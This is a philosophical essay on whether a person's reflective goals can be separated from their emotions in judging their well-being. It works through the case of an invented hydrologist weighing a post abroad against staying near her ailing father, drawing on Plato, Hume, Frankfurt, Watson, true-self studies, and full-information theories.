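# Whether a person's reflective goals can be separated from their emotions in deciding what is good for them

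## What it would mean to separate reflective goals from emotions

A reflective goal is an aim that someone endorses after thinking calmly about their life as a whole. People's feelings often draw them towards something else. Philosophers since Plato have argued over whether reflective goals are really separate from emotion, and whether they should settle what is good for a person, which philosophers call well-being. The dispute matters in practice to guardians, doctors and policymakers, who have to act in the interest of someone whose reflective goals and feelings may conflict.

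Mara, an invented example, is a hydrologist in her forties. An agency abroad has offered her a three-year post doing the work she trained for, and after thinking it over for several weeks, she plans to accept. Her father, who lives a short drive away, is in poor health. Whenever she imagines telling him or being at the airport, she feels dread. The dread has continued without changing her mind about the plan.

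Whether going would be good for Mara is a question about her well-being, separate from the moral question of whether she owes it to her father to stay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains well-being as how well a life is going for the person living it. The philosopher T.M. Scanlon doubted that people have much use for this notion when they choose. He thought that giving up comfort now for health later feels like a sacrifice, not a trade within one's own good. The encyclopedia responds with a choice very like Mara's, whether to take a highly paid job many miles from friends and family, in which it does seem possible to weigh one part of one's own good against another.

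### Desires, values and feelings

It is hard to say which of Mara's attitudes are desires, because accounts of desire differ. On the most widely held account, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about. Mara has drafted her acceptance and looked at flats, so on this account she desires to go. On a rival account, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true and displeasure when it seems false. It is less clear that Mara desires to go in this sense, since the prospect of leaving makes her miserable. Scanlon describes one kind of desire in which the thought of a thing keeps coming back in a favourable light. Mara keeps thinking of reasons to stay, so Scanlon would say she has a desire to stay too.

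If every desire is a disposition to feel pleasure, and a goal is a kind of desire, then a goal wholly separate from feeling is impossible by definition, and no experiment is needed to show it. The action-based account leaves the question open, which is a good reason to start from it.

A person's values are the things she judges to be good or worth having, which is different from wanting them. Mara values her profession even on days when she feels no enthusiasm for it. She also values being there for her father.

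The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "Mara prefers going to staying". Mara can desire both without contradiction, but she can't strictly prefer each to the other. So anyone who reports that she "reflectively prefers" going and "emotionally prefers" staying must have two rankings in mind, from different times or standpoints, and needs to explain which one is hers. She may also have no ranking yet. The entry distinguishes three kinds of gap in a person's preferences: those that further thought could fill in only one way, those it could fill in several ways, and those it wouldn't fill because the goods at stake resist comparison. If Mara's ranking could go several ways, calm thought would create her preference rather than discover it.

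Her reflective goal is to take the post. The word "calm" in the definition of a reflective goal describes how she thought, but not what motivated her.

Emotions and moods are both emotional states with valence, meaning that they are pleasant or unpleasant. Rust (2026), in *Emotions, Moods, and Affective States*, finds broad agreement on that point but much dispute about the rest. Rust takes as a baseline the textbook definition of an emotion as an immediate positive or negative response to a thought or event, made up of bodily changes, behaviour and feelings. A mood is diffuse and long-lasting and has no identifiable trigger. Mara's dread is an emotion by this definition, because the thought of leaving her father sets it off. A month of low spirits about nothing in particular would be a mood. The distinction is not firm, since one of the American Psychological Association's two definitions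 of mood is "a short-lived emotional state", but it can matter. The psychologist Richard Lazarus proposed that emotions appraise particular encounters while moods appraise how things are going overall. If he is right, a low mood might reflect Mara's bad winter and have little to do with the job.

Emotions also depend on how a person sees her situation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Emotion* gives the example of two people who lose their jobs, one of whom reacts with anger and the other with joy. Theorists have long disagreed about what an emotion is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on emotion sorts their answers into experiences, evaluations and motivations. If Mara's dread is only an experience, she can take it into account when she reflects. If it is an evaluation, it is already an assessment of leaving, and it competes with the one she reached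 by thinking.

An attachment is a lasting emotional bond to a person, place or project that disposes someone to many different feelings over time. Because Mara is attached to her father, she worries when the phone rings late, enjoys his jokes and gets irritated when he skips his pills. She is still attached to him on an afternoon when she is absorbed in groundwater data and feels nothing about him. So if she waited for the dread to pass, the attachment would remain. She may also be attached to her work, in which case she has emotional bonds that pull her both toward the plan and away from it.

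### Three families of theories of well-being

Theories of well-being usually fall into three families. Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. For them the dread is bad for Mara in itself, in proportion to its intensity and duration, and the value of her plan depends on how the years abroad would feel compared with the years at home, not on how carefully she considered it. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, so the dread matters if it comes with a desire to stay. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, benefit people for reasons other than being pleasant or wanted. For them the dread matters mainly as a sign that Mara is about to lose one of these goods, time with someone she loves, though achievement in her work may also be on the list.

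People who reject hedonism usually cite Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that would give its user any experiences she liked without her knowing she was being deceived. Suppose it gave Mara the experience of good work abroad and of evenings with her father. Many people think she would be missing what she cared about, because she wanted to be with her father and not just to feel as if she were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against treating this as a quick refutation, since a hedonist can reply that we get more pleasure by caring about things other than pleasure. Still, the example suggests that getting rid of the dread is different from addressing what the dread is about.

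Reflective goals fit most naturally into desire theories. The simplest desire theory counts whatever a person wants now, which gives the wrong answer for an angry boy whose mother forbids him to go to a nightclub and who, with a gun to his own head, wants to pull the trigger to get back at her. Adding up satisfied desires over a lifetime doesn't solve the problem either. Derek Parfit imagined an addictive drug that gives no pleasure, costs nothing and creates a strong desire for itself every morning, which the addict can always satisfy. The total of satisfied desires rises, yet the addict seems to have had no reason to start. One revision gives priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, and a further one asks what the person would want if fully informed. The first handles the boy and the addict but helps less with Mara, because her wish to be near her father in his last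 years can itself be a desire about the shape of her life.

### Separate in origin, in operation or in authority

Someone who calls Mara's goal separate from her emotions could mean any of three things. Separation in origin is the historical claim that the goal formed without feeling. Separation in operation is the psychological claim that a person can reflect, weigh and conclude without feeling. Separation in authority is the evaluative claim that we may set Mara's feelings aside and go by her goal in deciding what is good for her. An attitude has authority in this sense if it settles what is good for her even when her other attitudes conflict with it. Someone who says "She thought it through calmly, so the dread doesn't count" is drawing a conclusion about authority from a claim about operation alone.

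A person's reflective goals can operate separately from their emotions even if the goals originated in those emotions. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, part of his eighteenth-century *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume describes a merchant who calmly adds up what he owes, but does so because he wants to pay his debt and go to market. Mara might likewise compare salaries and contracts without feeling any emotion, to pursue an ambition that began with a frightening drought in her childhood.

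Conversely, a person can form a goal without emotion but need emotion to reflect on it. Suppose she first adopted the goal of working abroad at nineteen, when she ticked a box on a careers form and felt nothing. Years later she asks whether to keep that goal, and finds that she can't compare the post with her father's last years until she lets herself feel what each would be like.

Neither kind of separation makes a person's reflective goals authoritative about what is good for them. If Mara chooses the post entirely by spreadsheet, with salary in the top row, a hedonist will still count the misery of the next three years, and an objective list theorist will still ask what has happened to her relationship with her father. Keeping emotion out of the decision doesn't show that she weighed the right things.

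A goal can have authority in deciding what is good for a person even when it depends on emotion. A man might resolve to stop drinking after a car crash, out of shame and fear, and renew that resolve every evening by remembering the crash. Emotion produced his resolve and sustains it, but most people would still say that the resolve has a better claim than the craving to settle what is good for him.

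Each claim therefore needs its own kind of support. A biography might establish the origin of a goal. Psychologists and neurologists can investigate how goals and emotions operate, though the results may be mixed. In *Pleasure and Desire*, a summary of part of his 2025 book on the explanation of action, Carruthers argues that goals are quite distinct from affective desires, but also that pleasure and displeasure play a part in nearly all decision making. So two states can differ in kind and still rarely operate separately. A claim about authority needs an argument about value, though facts about operation can inform that argument. If reflection fails without feeling, an adviser who tells Mara to suppress her feelings while she decides is giving bad advice. The adviser could take the more careful position that Mara's feelings should inform her thinking but carry no separate weight once she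 has reached a conclusion.

### Plato, Butler and Hume

*Of the influencing motives of the will*, Mattey's commentary on Hume, traces the idea that reason ought to win a contest with passion back at least to Book IV of Plato's *Republic*. In the translation hosted by the Internet Classics Archive, Socrates starts from the principle that the same thing cannot act in contrary ways in the same part, at the same time, towards the same object. A thirsty man sometimes refuses to drink, so something in him must urge him to drink and something else must forbid it. Socrates assigns the forbidding to reason. He finds a third part, spirit, in the story of Leontius, who longs to look at the corpses of executed men, gives in, and is furious with himself. Socrates concludes that reason ought to rule because it is wise and knows the interest of each part and of the whole.

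The argument from thirst is weaker than the one from knowledge. Opposition between impulses shows at most that they have two sources, not that one of the sources is reason. Mara's conflict could be between love of her work and love of her father. Even in Plato's own story, anger resists Leontius's desire, and anger is an emotion, though one on reason's side. Ruling for the good of the whole also takes more than overruling the other parts, since a ruler who knows the interest of every part has to look after whatever Mara's dread is about.

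Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century Anglican clergyman, argued that reflection has authority over passion even when passion is strong enough to prevail. His second sermon, available from Project Gutenberg, compares an animal that follows bait into a fatal snare with a man who foresees the same ruin and rushes in for a moment's gratification. Both follow their strongest desire, but Butler argues that only the man acts against his nature, because "cool self-love", a settled concern for one's own interest, is superior in kind to passion, however weak it is at the time. He holds that conscience, the faculty by which people approve or disapprove of their own motives, is superior in the same way.

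Butler's distinction between authority and strength is the most useful idea in the old debate, because it lets us claim that a principle has authority without claiming that it is strong. His support for the distinction is less secure. The snare example persuades because everyone already agrees that ruin is bad for the man, but neither of Mara's options would ruin her. Butler also recognises two superior principles, self-love and conscience, and self-love might favour the post while conscience favours her father. In *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*, he answers that the two always agree if we understand our true happiness, but he guarantees this only by including a future life under a perfect divine administration. For a reader who doesn't share that belief, the two principles may conflict, with nothing to settle which should prevail.

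Hume denied that reason and passion compete in the way Plato described. Reasoning, he argued, either relates ideas to one another, as in mathematics, or traces causes and effects. Learning that one thing causes another doesn't move someone who is indifferent to both. Since reason alone can't produce an impulse, it can't resist one either, because only a contrary impulse could do that. He concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". Strictly, he thought, a passion is unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief about what exists or leads someone to choose means that won't work. If Mara dreads leaving because she thinks her father will be alone, but her brother is moving in with him, her dread rests on a mistake and ought to ease once she learns of it. If she still dreads leaving after that, her dread is no longer unreasonable by Hume's standard.

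Hume says that what people take for reason in such struggles is usually a calm passion, a real desire that causes so little disturbance that people mistake it for a judgement. His examples include benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children. On this account, Mara's plan is a calm passion and her dread a violent one. Her steady affection for her father may also be a calm passion, in which case there are calm passions on both sides of her struggle.

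Hume's premise remains in dispute. Scanlon, John McDowell and others think that a judgement about what is good, or about what one has reason to do, can move a person without a prior desire. If Hume is right, reflective goals do not have a separate origin from emotions, since every end goes back to some passion. Much of the reasoning can still be dispassionate, like the merchant's sums. Butler's claim can also still hold, because he never said that conscience was strong. Hume himself ranks calm passions above violent ones, and calls it a virtue, "strength of mind", when the calm ones prevail. But calmness describes only how a passion feels, and a calm wish can be foolish. Anyone who wants Mara's plan to outrank her dread needs a better mark of which desire is really hers. One candidate is that she wants to be moved by it, which is a desire about her own desires.

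## Whether second-order desires speak for the person

A smoker can want a cigarette and also wish that he didn't want it. His wish is a second-order desire, a desire about one of his own desires. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used such desires to explain how someone can take sides in a conflict within himself. If he is right, we might say that Mara's plan is more truly hers than her dread, because the plan is what she wants to act on.

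### Frankfurt's three addicts

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, defines a person's will as the desire that moves them to act, or would if they acted. He distinguishes two ways of wanting to have a desire. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients, while hoping that he never takes it. Someone else might want a desire to be the one that moves him to act. Frankfurt calls this second kind of wanting a second-order volition, and he thinks that only creatures with such volitions are persons.

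Mara might want to feel some dread about leaving her father, because she would be ashamed to feel nothing, and still not want the dread to determine her decision.

Frankfurt imagines three addicts with the same irresistible physical addiction. The unwilling addict hates his craving and always fights it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he wants to act on the desire to refrain. Frankfurt says that by siding with this desire, the addict makes it "more truly his own" and withdraws himself from the craving. He can therefore sensibly say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own, although both desires are literally his.

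The wanton addict may feel the same conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted to be addicted and would try to renew the craving if it faded. Frankfurt thinks the willing addict's will is not free, since he would take the drug whatever he wanted his will to be. But he takes it freely, and may be morally responsible for doing so, because he has made the desire his own.

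Frankfurt's distinction between persons and wantons differs from Plato's contest between reason and appetite. A wanton can reason very well about how to get what he wants, but he lacks any concern about which wants he acts on. A second-order volition also doesn't have to come from reflection. Some people act kindly and want to be kind without ever thinking about it, and Frankfurt adds in a footnote that a person may form these volitions capriciously, without serious thought about what is at stake. Many second-order volitions are therefore not reflective goals.

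### From what is one's own to what is good for one

Frankfurt was writing about freedom. He comes closest to well-being when he explains why people want a free will: having one satisfies their higher-order desires, while lacking one leaves them estranged from themselves. He also says that there are other good things in life, which a person with a free will may not have. Anyone who wants to use his account to give reflective goals authority has to add some premises. The argument could run as follows:

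1. When a person's desires conflict, the desire she wants to act on is more truly her own.
2. When her desires conflict, it is better for her to satisfy the one that is more truly her own.
3. People want to act on their reflective goals, and not on the desires that come with contrary feelings.
4. So when a person's reflective goals conflict with her feelings, it is better for her to satisfy her reflective goals.

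The conclusion follows from the premises, and the argument implies, as most people would expect, that getting off the drug would be good for the unwilling addict. Its implication for the willing addict is less plausible. Suppose he has a faint desire for the health he is losing, and wishes he didn't, because it spoils his enjoyment. He wants to act on the craving, so the argument implies that the drug is better for him than his health. Frankfurt never said that, and one can accept everything he says about the addict's responsibility and still think the addict is ruining his life.

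The premise about reflective goals is also only a generalisation. Mara could keep to her plan after weeks of thought and still wish she were someone whose love for her father would make her abandon it. Her second-order desire would then favour the feeling.

### Watson's objection

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) asks why someone couldn't be a wanton about his second-order desires. Such a person might notice that he wants to act on one desire and not another, and not care about that preference either. Watson argues that second-order volitions are just desires, so bringing them into a conflict only adds contenders. If Mara wants to go, wants to stay, and wants her wish to go to prevail, she has three desires, and we still need to know why the third should speak for her.

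Watson's own answer relies on the difference between valuing something and desiring it. A mother may feel a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath. She places no value at all on drowning the child, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. A person's valuational system, in Watson's terms, is whatever combines with her factual beliefs to produce her judgements about what to do, all things considered. Her motivational system is whatever moves her to act. She is free to the extent that her values determine what she does.

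He also thinks that Frankfurt has the usual order backwards. People deciding what to do normally ask which course of action is most worth taking, rather than which of their desires they want to act on, and they may settle on something they had not wanted before. Mara asked herself whether the post was worth three years abroad. Once she judged that it was, she naturally wanted to act on her desire to go, but that second-order volition came from the judgement, which also gives it whatever standing it has.

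For Watson, feelings and appetites can still be part of what a person values, even though they arise without her judging anything to be good. We value a good dinner partly because we get hungry, and a person who lost all appetite and lived on tasteless capsules would have lost something worthwhile.

One of Watson's examples closely resembles Mara's situation. A person may be reluctant to move away from her family, and feel guilty about the idea, only because of how she grew up. If she doesn't now judge that she should stay, Watson counts her reluctance as nonrational in the same way as a craving, even if she calls it a duty. Mara's dread could be like this. But she also values being there for her father, so some of what she feels may express her values. An outsider who heard only that she felt guilty couldn't tell whether the guilt reflected her values or only her upbringing.

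Watson defines a person's values as the principles and ends that she would set out "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment" as defining a good and defensible life. He treats them as her point of view because she can reject some of them by appeal to others, but can't step back from all of them at once and still have a standpoint from which to judge. That seems right about judging, but she can still be mistaken about what is good for her, even if she has no other standpoint.

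In *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), Watson wrote that his earlier account had been too rationalistic because it treated valuing something as the same as judging it good. A person can judge something good and not care about it. She can also fully support a choice that she doesn't think is best, as when someone takes up a dangerous sport for the thrill. Mara might conclude that the post is the better option but stay with her father anyway, and feel no weakness or regret. On the 1975 account, she acted against her values. Some philosophers take such cases to show that what people care about reveals more of who they are than what they endorse.

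### Where the series of desires stops

If Mara's wish to go is her own only because she wants to act on it, we can ask what makes that higher-order wish her own. If the answer is a still higher desire, the same question applies to that desire, and so on without end. Frankfurt saw this problem in 1971. He said that the series has no theoretical limit, and that only common sense and "a saving fatigue" keep people from extending it obsessively.

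Frankfurt's first solution was decisive commitment. Someone who wants without reservation to be motivated by the desire to concentrate on his work has decided that there are no further questions to ask about that motive. Watson replied that this is arbitrary if it only means refusing to consider higher-order desires. He added that if commitment is what makes a desire a person's own, she can commit herself directly to a course of action, and the hierarchy of desires is unnecessary. Mara might also declare the matter closed because she can't bear to think about her father any longer, and to an observer that would look just as decisive.

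In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt compared a person reflecting on her desires to someone checking a sum. After getting the same answer a few times, she can stop without being arbitrary, because she has reason to expect that further checks would agree. Likewise, a wholehearted person has no conflict left and expects to find none if she looks again. This gives her a reason to stop, which a mere decision would not. But a sum has a right answer regardless of who adds it up, and Frankfurt doesn't claim that there is a right answer about which desire to want. Her repeated checks show that she would keep agreeing with herself, as would someone with a settled prejudice.

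Frankfurt's further answer appeals to satisfaction. Sayre-McCord and Smith, in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, explain that a person is satisfied with a higher-order desire if she has no still higher-order aversion to it. This stops the regress, because the absence of an aversion isn't another attitude that needs approval. But it also makes satisfaction very easy to achieve. A desire may go unopposed and still be arbitrary or have nothing to do with what the person values. The philosopher Michael Bratman pointed out that someone might also be satisfied because of depression or exhaustion. A depressed woman who sees no point in changing anything about herself would pass the test. This is a problem for using the hierarchy to rank reflection above emotional states, since her emotional state decides what counts as her reflective view.

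Bratman suggests that a desire is someone's own if she has a policy of treating it as giving her a reason. Such policies last and organise her life over time. If Mara has long planned around her ambition, her policy connects this decision with earlier ones, as a passing higher-order wish would not. Sayre-McCord and Smith ask whether she could have such a policy while believing that her ambition gives her no reason at all. If she could, it is hard to see why the policy would make the ambition her own. If she couldn't, the policy seems to include a judgement about what is worth doing, which brings Bratman's view closer to Watson's than he intended.

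On their own proposal, a belief or desire is a person's own, in one important sense, if it is robust, whether or not she approves of it. A robust belief or desire would tend to survive new experience, information and reflection. An alcoholic may sincerely want not to act on her desire to get drunk, and yet the desire may be so central to her that she could not honestly disown it. Frankfurt's hierarchy may still be useful for identifying which desires she owns willingly. But if "her own" just means "characteristic of her", the fact that a desire is her own seems a weak reason to think that satisfying it is good for her. A lifelong envy of one's sister is also characteristic, and few people would say that it is good to satisfy it.

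### Two conflicts with the same structure

Two cases from an online discussion of second-order desires show the difficulty. In one, a woman addicted to heroin spends much of her time wanting it and wishes she didn't. In the other, a gay man's parents taught him that homosexuality is disgusting and wrong. He is attracted to a friend and desperately wants not to be.

A heroin addict who wants to stop wanting heroin and a gay man who wants to be straight each have a persistent desire and a second-order desire to be rid of it. Yet many people would help the addict to stop wanting heroin, but would help the gay man to stop wanting to be straight. They think that her craving and his shame are alien to the person who feels them. If a second-order desire had authority simply because it was about another desire, it would have authority in both cases or in neither.

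The Dish's *The True Self* (2011) collects responses to a real conflict like the man's. The philosopher Joshua Knobe had written about Mark Pierpont, a follower of the ex-gay movement, and observed that people's view of which side is the real Pierpont depends on whether they think a gay life is valuable. The writer Noah Millman answered that Pierpont would probably say the real him was the one in conflict, since both the desires and the repression came from him. Millman's description may be the most accurate, but it gives no guidance about which side to favour.

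A defender of second-order desires can reply that the gay man wants to be straight only because he wants to do the right thing and falsely believes that being attracted to men is wrong. The addict, however, is right that heroin gets in the way of her work, her health and other things she cares about. If someone invented a version without those effects, she would probably mind her craving much less. So perhaps second-order desires have authority when they don't rest on false beliefs.

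This reply explains the difference between the two people, but it has problems. The man's mistake, if it is one, is moral. Hume's test for an unreasonable passion covers errors about what exists and which means will work, and the man may have made neither. We can call his belief false only if we already have a view about whether gay relationships are good, and a devout adviser with the opposite view could use the same reply to defend the shame. The man's disgust may also outlast the belief. People who leave a strict religion often feel guilty for years about things they no longer think are wrong.

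Another man might want to be straight without believing anything false. Suppose he wants a partner but lives where there are hardly any other gay men and can't afford to move. His wish is a sensible response to his circumstances, although moving him to a city would help him as much as changing his desires would. The wish is evidence only that having a partner would be good for him, and we can learn that without giving second-order desires special weight.

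It isn't always clear which desire is the second-order one, either. We could also say that the man raised to be ashamed has a first-order desire to avoid sex with men, and a second-order desire to lose that aversion. He may well want to lose both the attraction and the aversion, on different days or even at once. And if we find the right answer by correcting his beliefs, then the answer depends on his being well informed rather than on which desire is second-order. That leads back to the version of desire theory in which a person's good is what they would want if fully informed.

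### Huckleberry Finn and Emily

Philosophers have also looked for cases in which a person's considered judgement is worse than the feeling it opposes. The best-known case comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a boy from a slaveholding town, is helping Jim escape from slavery. He believes that this is wrong because it is stealing from Jim's owner, and he sets out to turn Jim in. When he meets men hunting for runaway slaves, he lies to protect his friend, and afterwards he blames himself for being too weak to do what he thinks is right.

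Jonathan Bennett used the story in a 1974 essay to argue that sympathy can be a check on bad moral principles. In 1999 Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder went further and argued that Huck deserves credit for protecting Jim, because his kindness belongs to a large and well-connected part of his character, whatever he believes about his duty. Frankfurt's hierarchy makes this hard to see, because Huck wants to act on his conscience and fails. Watson could say that Huck's conscience is merely a product of his upbringing, but Huck has no rival judgement that protecting Jim is right. As far as he can tell, he has thought about it and concluded that it is wrong.

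Huck's story, though, is about moral worth rather than his own good. Protecting Jim exposes Huck to danger, and it would have been admirable even if it had ended badly for him. So the example is little help in deciding whether a person's reflective goals settle what is good for them.

Arpaly's paper *On Acting Rationally against One's Best Judgment* (2000) comes closer. A best judgement is a verdict that one option is better all things considered, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* distinguishes from thinking it better in some respect. Many philosophers have assumed that acting against such a verdict is always irrational. Arpaly describes Emily, who believes that she ought to get a doctorate in chemistry. Once she starts, she becomes restless and sad. She is responding to real features of the programme, such as research that makes little use of her talents,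 and these features give her good reasons to leave, given her own beliefs and desires. But she doesn't recognise them as reasons, and when she quits, she thinks she has been weak. *acting rationally* (2019), a blog summary of the paper, stresses that Emily quits rationally even though she never deliberates about quitting.

Arpaly argues that a person's best judgement is only one of their beliefs, and that they may have reached it by overlooking much of what they know and want. *Rational Akrasia* (2009) reproduces a passage from her book *Unprincipled Virtue* in which she grants that acting against one's judgement is still slightly irrational, because one's actions don't match one's thinking, but holds that in some cases following the judgement would be much more irrational.

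If Arpaly is right, Mara can't assume that her conclusion takes account of all her reasons just because she thought about it for weeks. Her dread might be a response to something she noticed without realizing it, such as how slowly her father now gets up from his chair, or it might be a fear of airports. Arpaly doesn't claim that feelings are usually right, and she gives no easy way for someone to tell whether their own feeling responds to a real reason. Emily would have felt exactly the same if she had been lazy, and we know she wasn't only because Arpaly tells us what caused the feeling.

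Rationality is not the same as well-being either. Emily's choice can make sense given what she believes and wants, and still turn out badly because some of her beliefs are false. But the example does remove one argument for giving reflective goals authority, that they sum up everything the person has reason to want.

### Experiments on the true self

Much of the appeal of Frankfurt's account comes from the feeling that the unwilling addict's craving isn't really him. Psychologists and philosophers have tried to find out where such feelings come from by asking people about the "true self". George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe published three studies in 2014, the first two with 130 and 201 people. *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated those two with 803 Americans recruited online.

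In the first study, participants read short descriptions of people who had changed. Four had changed for the better, four for the worse, and four in a morally neutral way, such as switching to a different kind of computer. The researchers reversed the moral changes for half the participants, so some read about a person who gave up drinking and others about one who took it up. Participants then said whether each change came from the person's true self (the deepest and most essential part of them), a surface self learned from other people, or neither.

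In the replication, people attributed an average of 2.72 of the four good changes to the true self, 2.14 of the four bad ones and 1.46 of the neutral ones. They also rated the person as truer to himself after a good change (6.81 on a nine-point scale) than after a bad one (5.23). The difference in the choice task was clear but smaller than in the original study. It explained about 20% of the variation not explained by other factors in the analysis, compared with 39% in the original.

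Results varied between the stories. About 65% of readers attributed a change away from alcoholism to the true self, compared with 35% for the opposite change. The pattern reversed for a story about a boss, with 44% for the good change and 59% for the bad one. The two directions of change differed little for a story about a romantic partner. Moral value matters to these judgements, but something else about the stories must matter too.

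The second study used changes that people of different politics would judge differently. Some fitted conservative values, such as an atheist becoming religious or a gay person becoming heterosexual, and others fitted liberal values, such as a sexist coming to believe in equality. Participants rated how far each change came from something that had always been deep within the person. In the replication, 414 liberals gave the liberal changes an average of 6.11 out of nine and the conservative changes 4.89. The 218 conservatives gave the liberal changes 5.57 and the conservative changes 6.63. The effect had been small in the original study and was far larger in the replication.

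These stories describe people who changed over time, whereas the unwilling addict is divided at a single time. The third original study came closer to Frankfurt's question, because it described a man whose beliefs about homosexuality conflicted with his feelings, but Lee and Feldman left it out of their replication, partly because it involved religion. In *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, Knobe (2024) imagines a divided person, Sandra, who feels a strong aversion to heroin but wishes she didn't, because all her friends use it. Her second-order desire opposes the aversion, just as the addict's opposes the craving, but people tend to think that the aversion belongs to her true self. Knobe concludes that people see the craving as outside the addict's true self because heroin is bad, not because the addict rejects the craving.

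He then changes the case so that neither desire is morally better. Sandra is now a student who stays up at night reading about one subject but, whenever she reflects on it, concludes that she ought to study another. According to Knobe, most people say that her true self lies in the subject she is drawn to, whereas Frankfurt's account implies the opposite. He gives no figures for this case, so it deserves less weight than the replicated studies. But it is the case most like Mara's, since neither working abroad nor staying near her father is obviously a bad thing to want.

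The experiments cast doubt on using the addict as evidence that second-order desires have authority. If readers regard his craving as not truly his because they think heroin is bad for him, their reaction does not support that claim. But the experiments do not prove that there is no true self, or that Frankfurt was wrong about the structure of the will. They measure what people say about others, and an addict can have a second-order volition whatever observers think.

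Using the true self, as people ordinarily understand it, to work out what is good for someone would also be circular. On Knobe's account, people first decide what is good and then take the true self to favour it. Asking about a person's values or happiness may not avoid the problem. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) reports that judgements about what someone values, and even whether someone is happy, also seem to depend on whether the observer approves of what that person does. When Mara's brother says the real Mara would never leave, and her colleagues say the real Mara is a hydrologist, each may be telling her what they would like her to do.

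## What a fully informed version of the person would want

Mara's brother and her colleagues disagree about who she really is, but none of them knows how either choice would turn out. A version of Mara who did know might be a better judge. Idealising accounts of well-being hold that what is good for her is what she would want, or would want for her actual self, if she were fully informed and reasoned well. These accounts treat good reflection as authoritative without assuming that Mara's present reflection is good enough.

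*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) traces the idea of consulting a fully informed version of the person to John Stuart Mill, who thought that the way to compare two options was to ask people fully acquainted with both. Henry Sidgwick later defined the desirable as what a person would desire if he had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what attaining it would be like. On this definition, being fully informed includes knowing how an outcome would feel. If someone were deciding whether to take a job far from their sick father, an adviser who knew the salary, the flight times and the father's diagnosis, but not what homesickness is like, would be missing some of the facts.

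### Brandt, Railton and Lewis

Richard Brandt's 1979 account tests a person's desires one at a time. *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Murphy, 1999) quotes his view that something belongs to a person's welfare only if he "would want it if he were fully rational". For Brandt, a desire is rational if it would survive, or arise from, what he called cognitive psychotherapy. In this process, the person repeatedly confronts the desire with relevant information, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Information is relevant if thinking about it would affect what he wants.

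Mara would go over her brother's promise to move in, her father's test results, the length of the flight and the work itself until repeating them no longer changed what she wanted. If her wish to stay faded, it would be irrational in Brandt's sense, and satisfying it would not be part of her welfare. Satisfying it would be part of her welfare if the wish survived, regardless of its content.

Brandt wanted only facts and logic to change Mara's desires. He excluded a therapist's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation. If Mara took a sedative before going over the facts, her calm would not count in favour of her plan. She may still feel whatever the facts themselves make her feel, and the test seems to depend on those feelings because it relies on her picturing the facts vividly.

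The ban on sedatives makes sense if the aim is to find out how the facts affect Mara's desires. The repetition is harder to justify. It guards against desires that persist only because she hasn't paid attention, but it can also numb people. If Mara pictured her father's funeral every evening for two months, she might come to care less about being near him, even though she learned nothing new after the first week. The philosopher Allan Gibbard pointed out that vivid facts can also put people off things that are fine to want. Someone who kept picturing what goes on inside other people's stomachs might become unable to eat in company.

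Brandt tried to keep his test realistic by counting a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection would actually diminish it. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, answers that the word "would" still makes the test about what is merely conceivable. This seems too quick, since it is a fact about sugar that it would dissolve in tea, whether or not anyone drops it in. But Mara would actually go numb, too, so even a perfectly accurate prediction of how the therapy would affect her wouldn't show that it had corrected anything.

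In Peter Railton's account, the fully informed version of a person acts as an adviser to the actual person. He defines a person's good as what he would want himself to want, or to pursue, if he contemplated his present situation "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and made no errors of reasoning (quoted in Loeb, *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, 1995). The informed Mara may therefore want the actual Mara to want something that she doesn't want for herself. The informed Mara doesn't need to phone the agency to ask about home leave, because she already knows the answer, but she would want the actual Mara to phone.

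Railton (1986) describes a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and homesick and wants a glass of milk, which he associates with home. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. An informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids. He would also have to consider his actual self's homesickness, just as an informed Mara would have to consider her dread. The dread counts more against going abroad if it would spoil her first six months there than if it would end when the plane landed.

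This works well if the dread is only an unpleasant experience. If it is a judgment about leaving, the adviser also has to decide whether she agrees with it, and her own emotions may affect that decision. Railton requires the adviser to be vividly informed and free of error, but he doesn't specify whether she is cheerful or grieving when she gives her advice.

David Lewis (1989), in *Dispositional theories of value*, proposed that to be a value is to be something we are disposed to value under ideal conditions. By valuing something he meant desiring to desire it, which gave second-order desires an authority Frankfurt had not claimed for them. Conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing, which, as Sobel notes, requires accurate powers of imagination but not knowledge of every true proposition. Lewis was analysing value in general, and Smith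 (1989), in the same symposium, gave a similar analysis of moral rightness. To apply Lewis's account to her well-being, Mara would imagine both futures as fully as she can and then ask which of her desires she wants to have.

Lewis's account doesn't require Mara to be calm when she imagines her options. That seems right, because someone who pictured her father's funeral and felt nothing would probably have failed to imagine it. But Mara also has to imagine the dull parts fully. She can picture the airport in great detail but has hardly thought about an ordinary Tuesday in her second year abroad, so her feelings currently respond to only a small part of what she is choosing.

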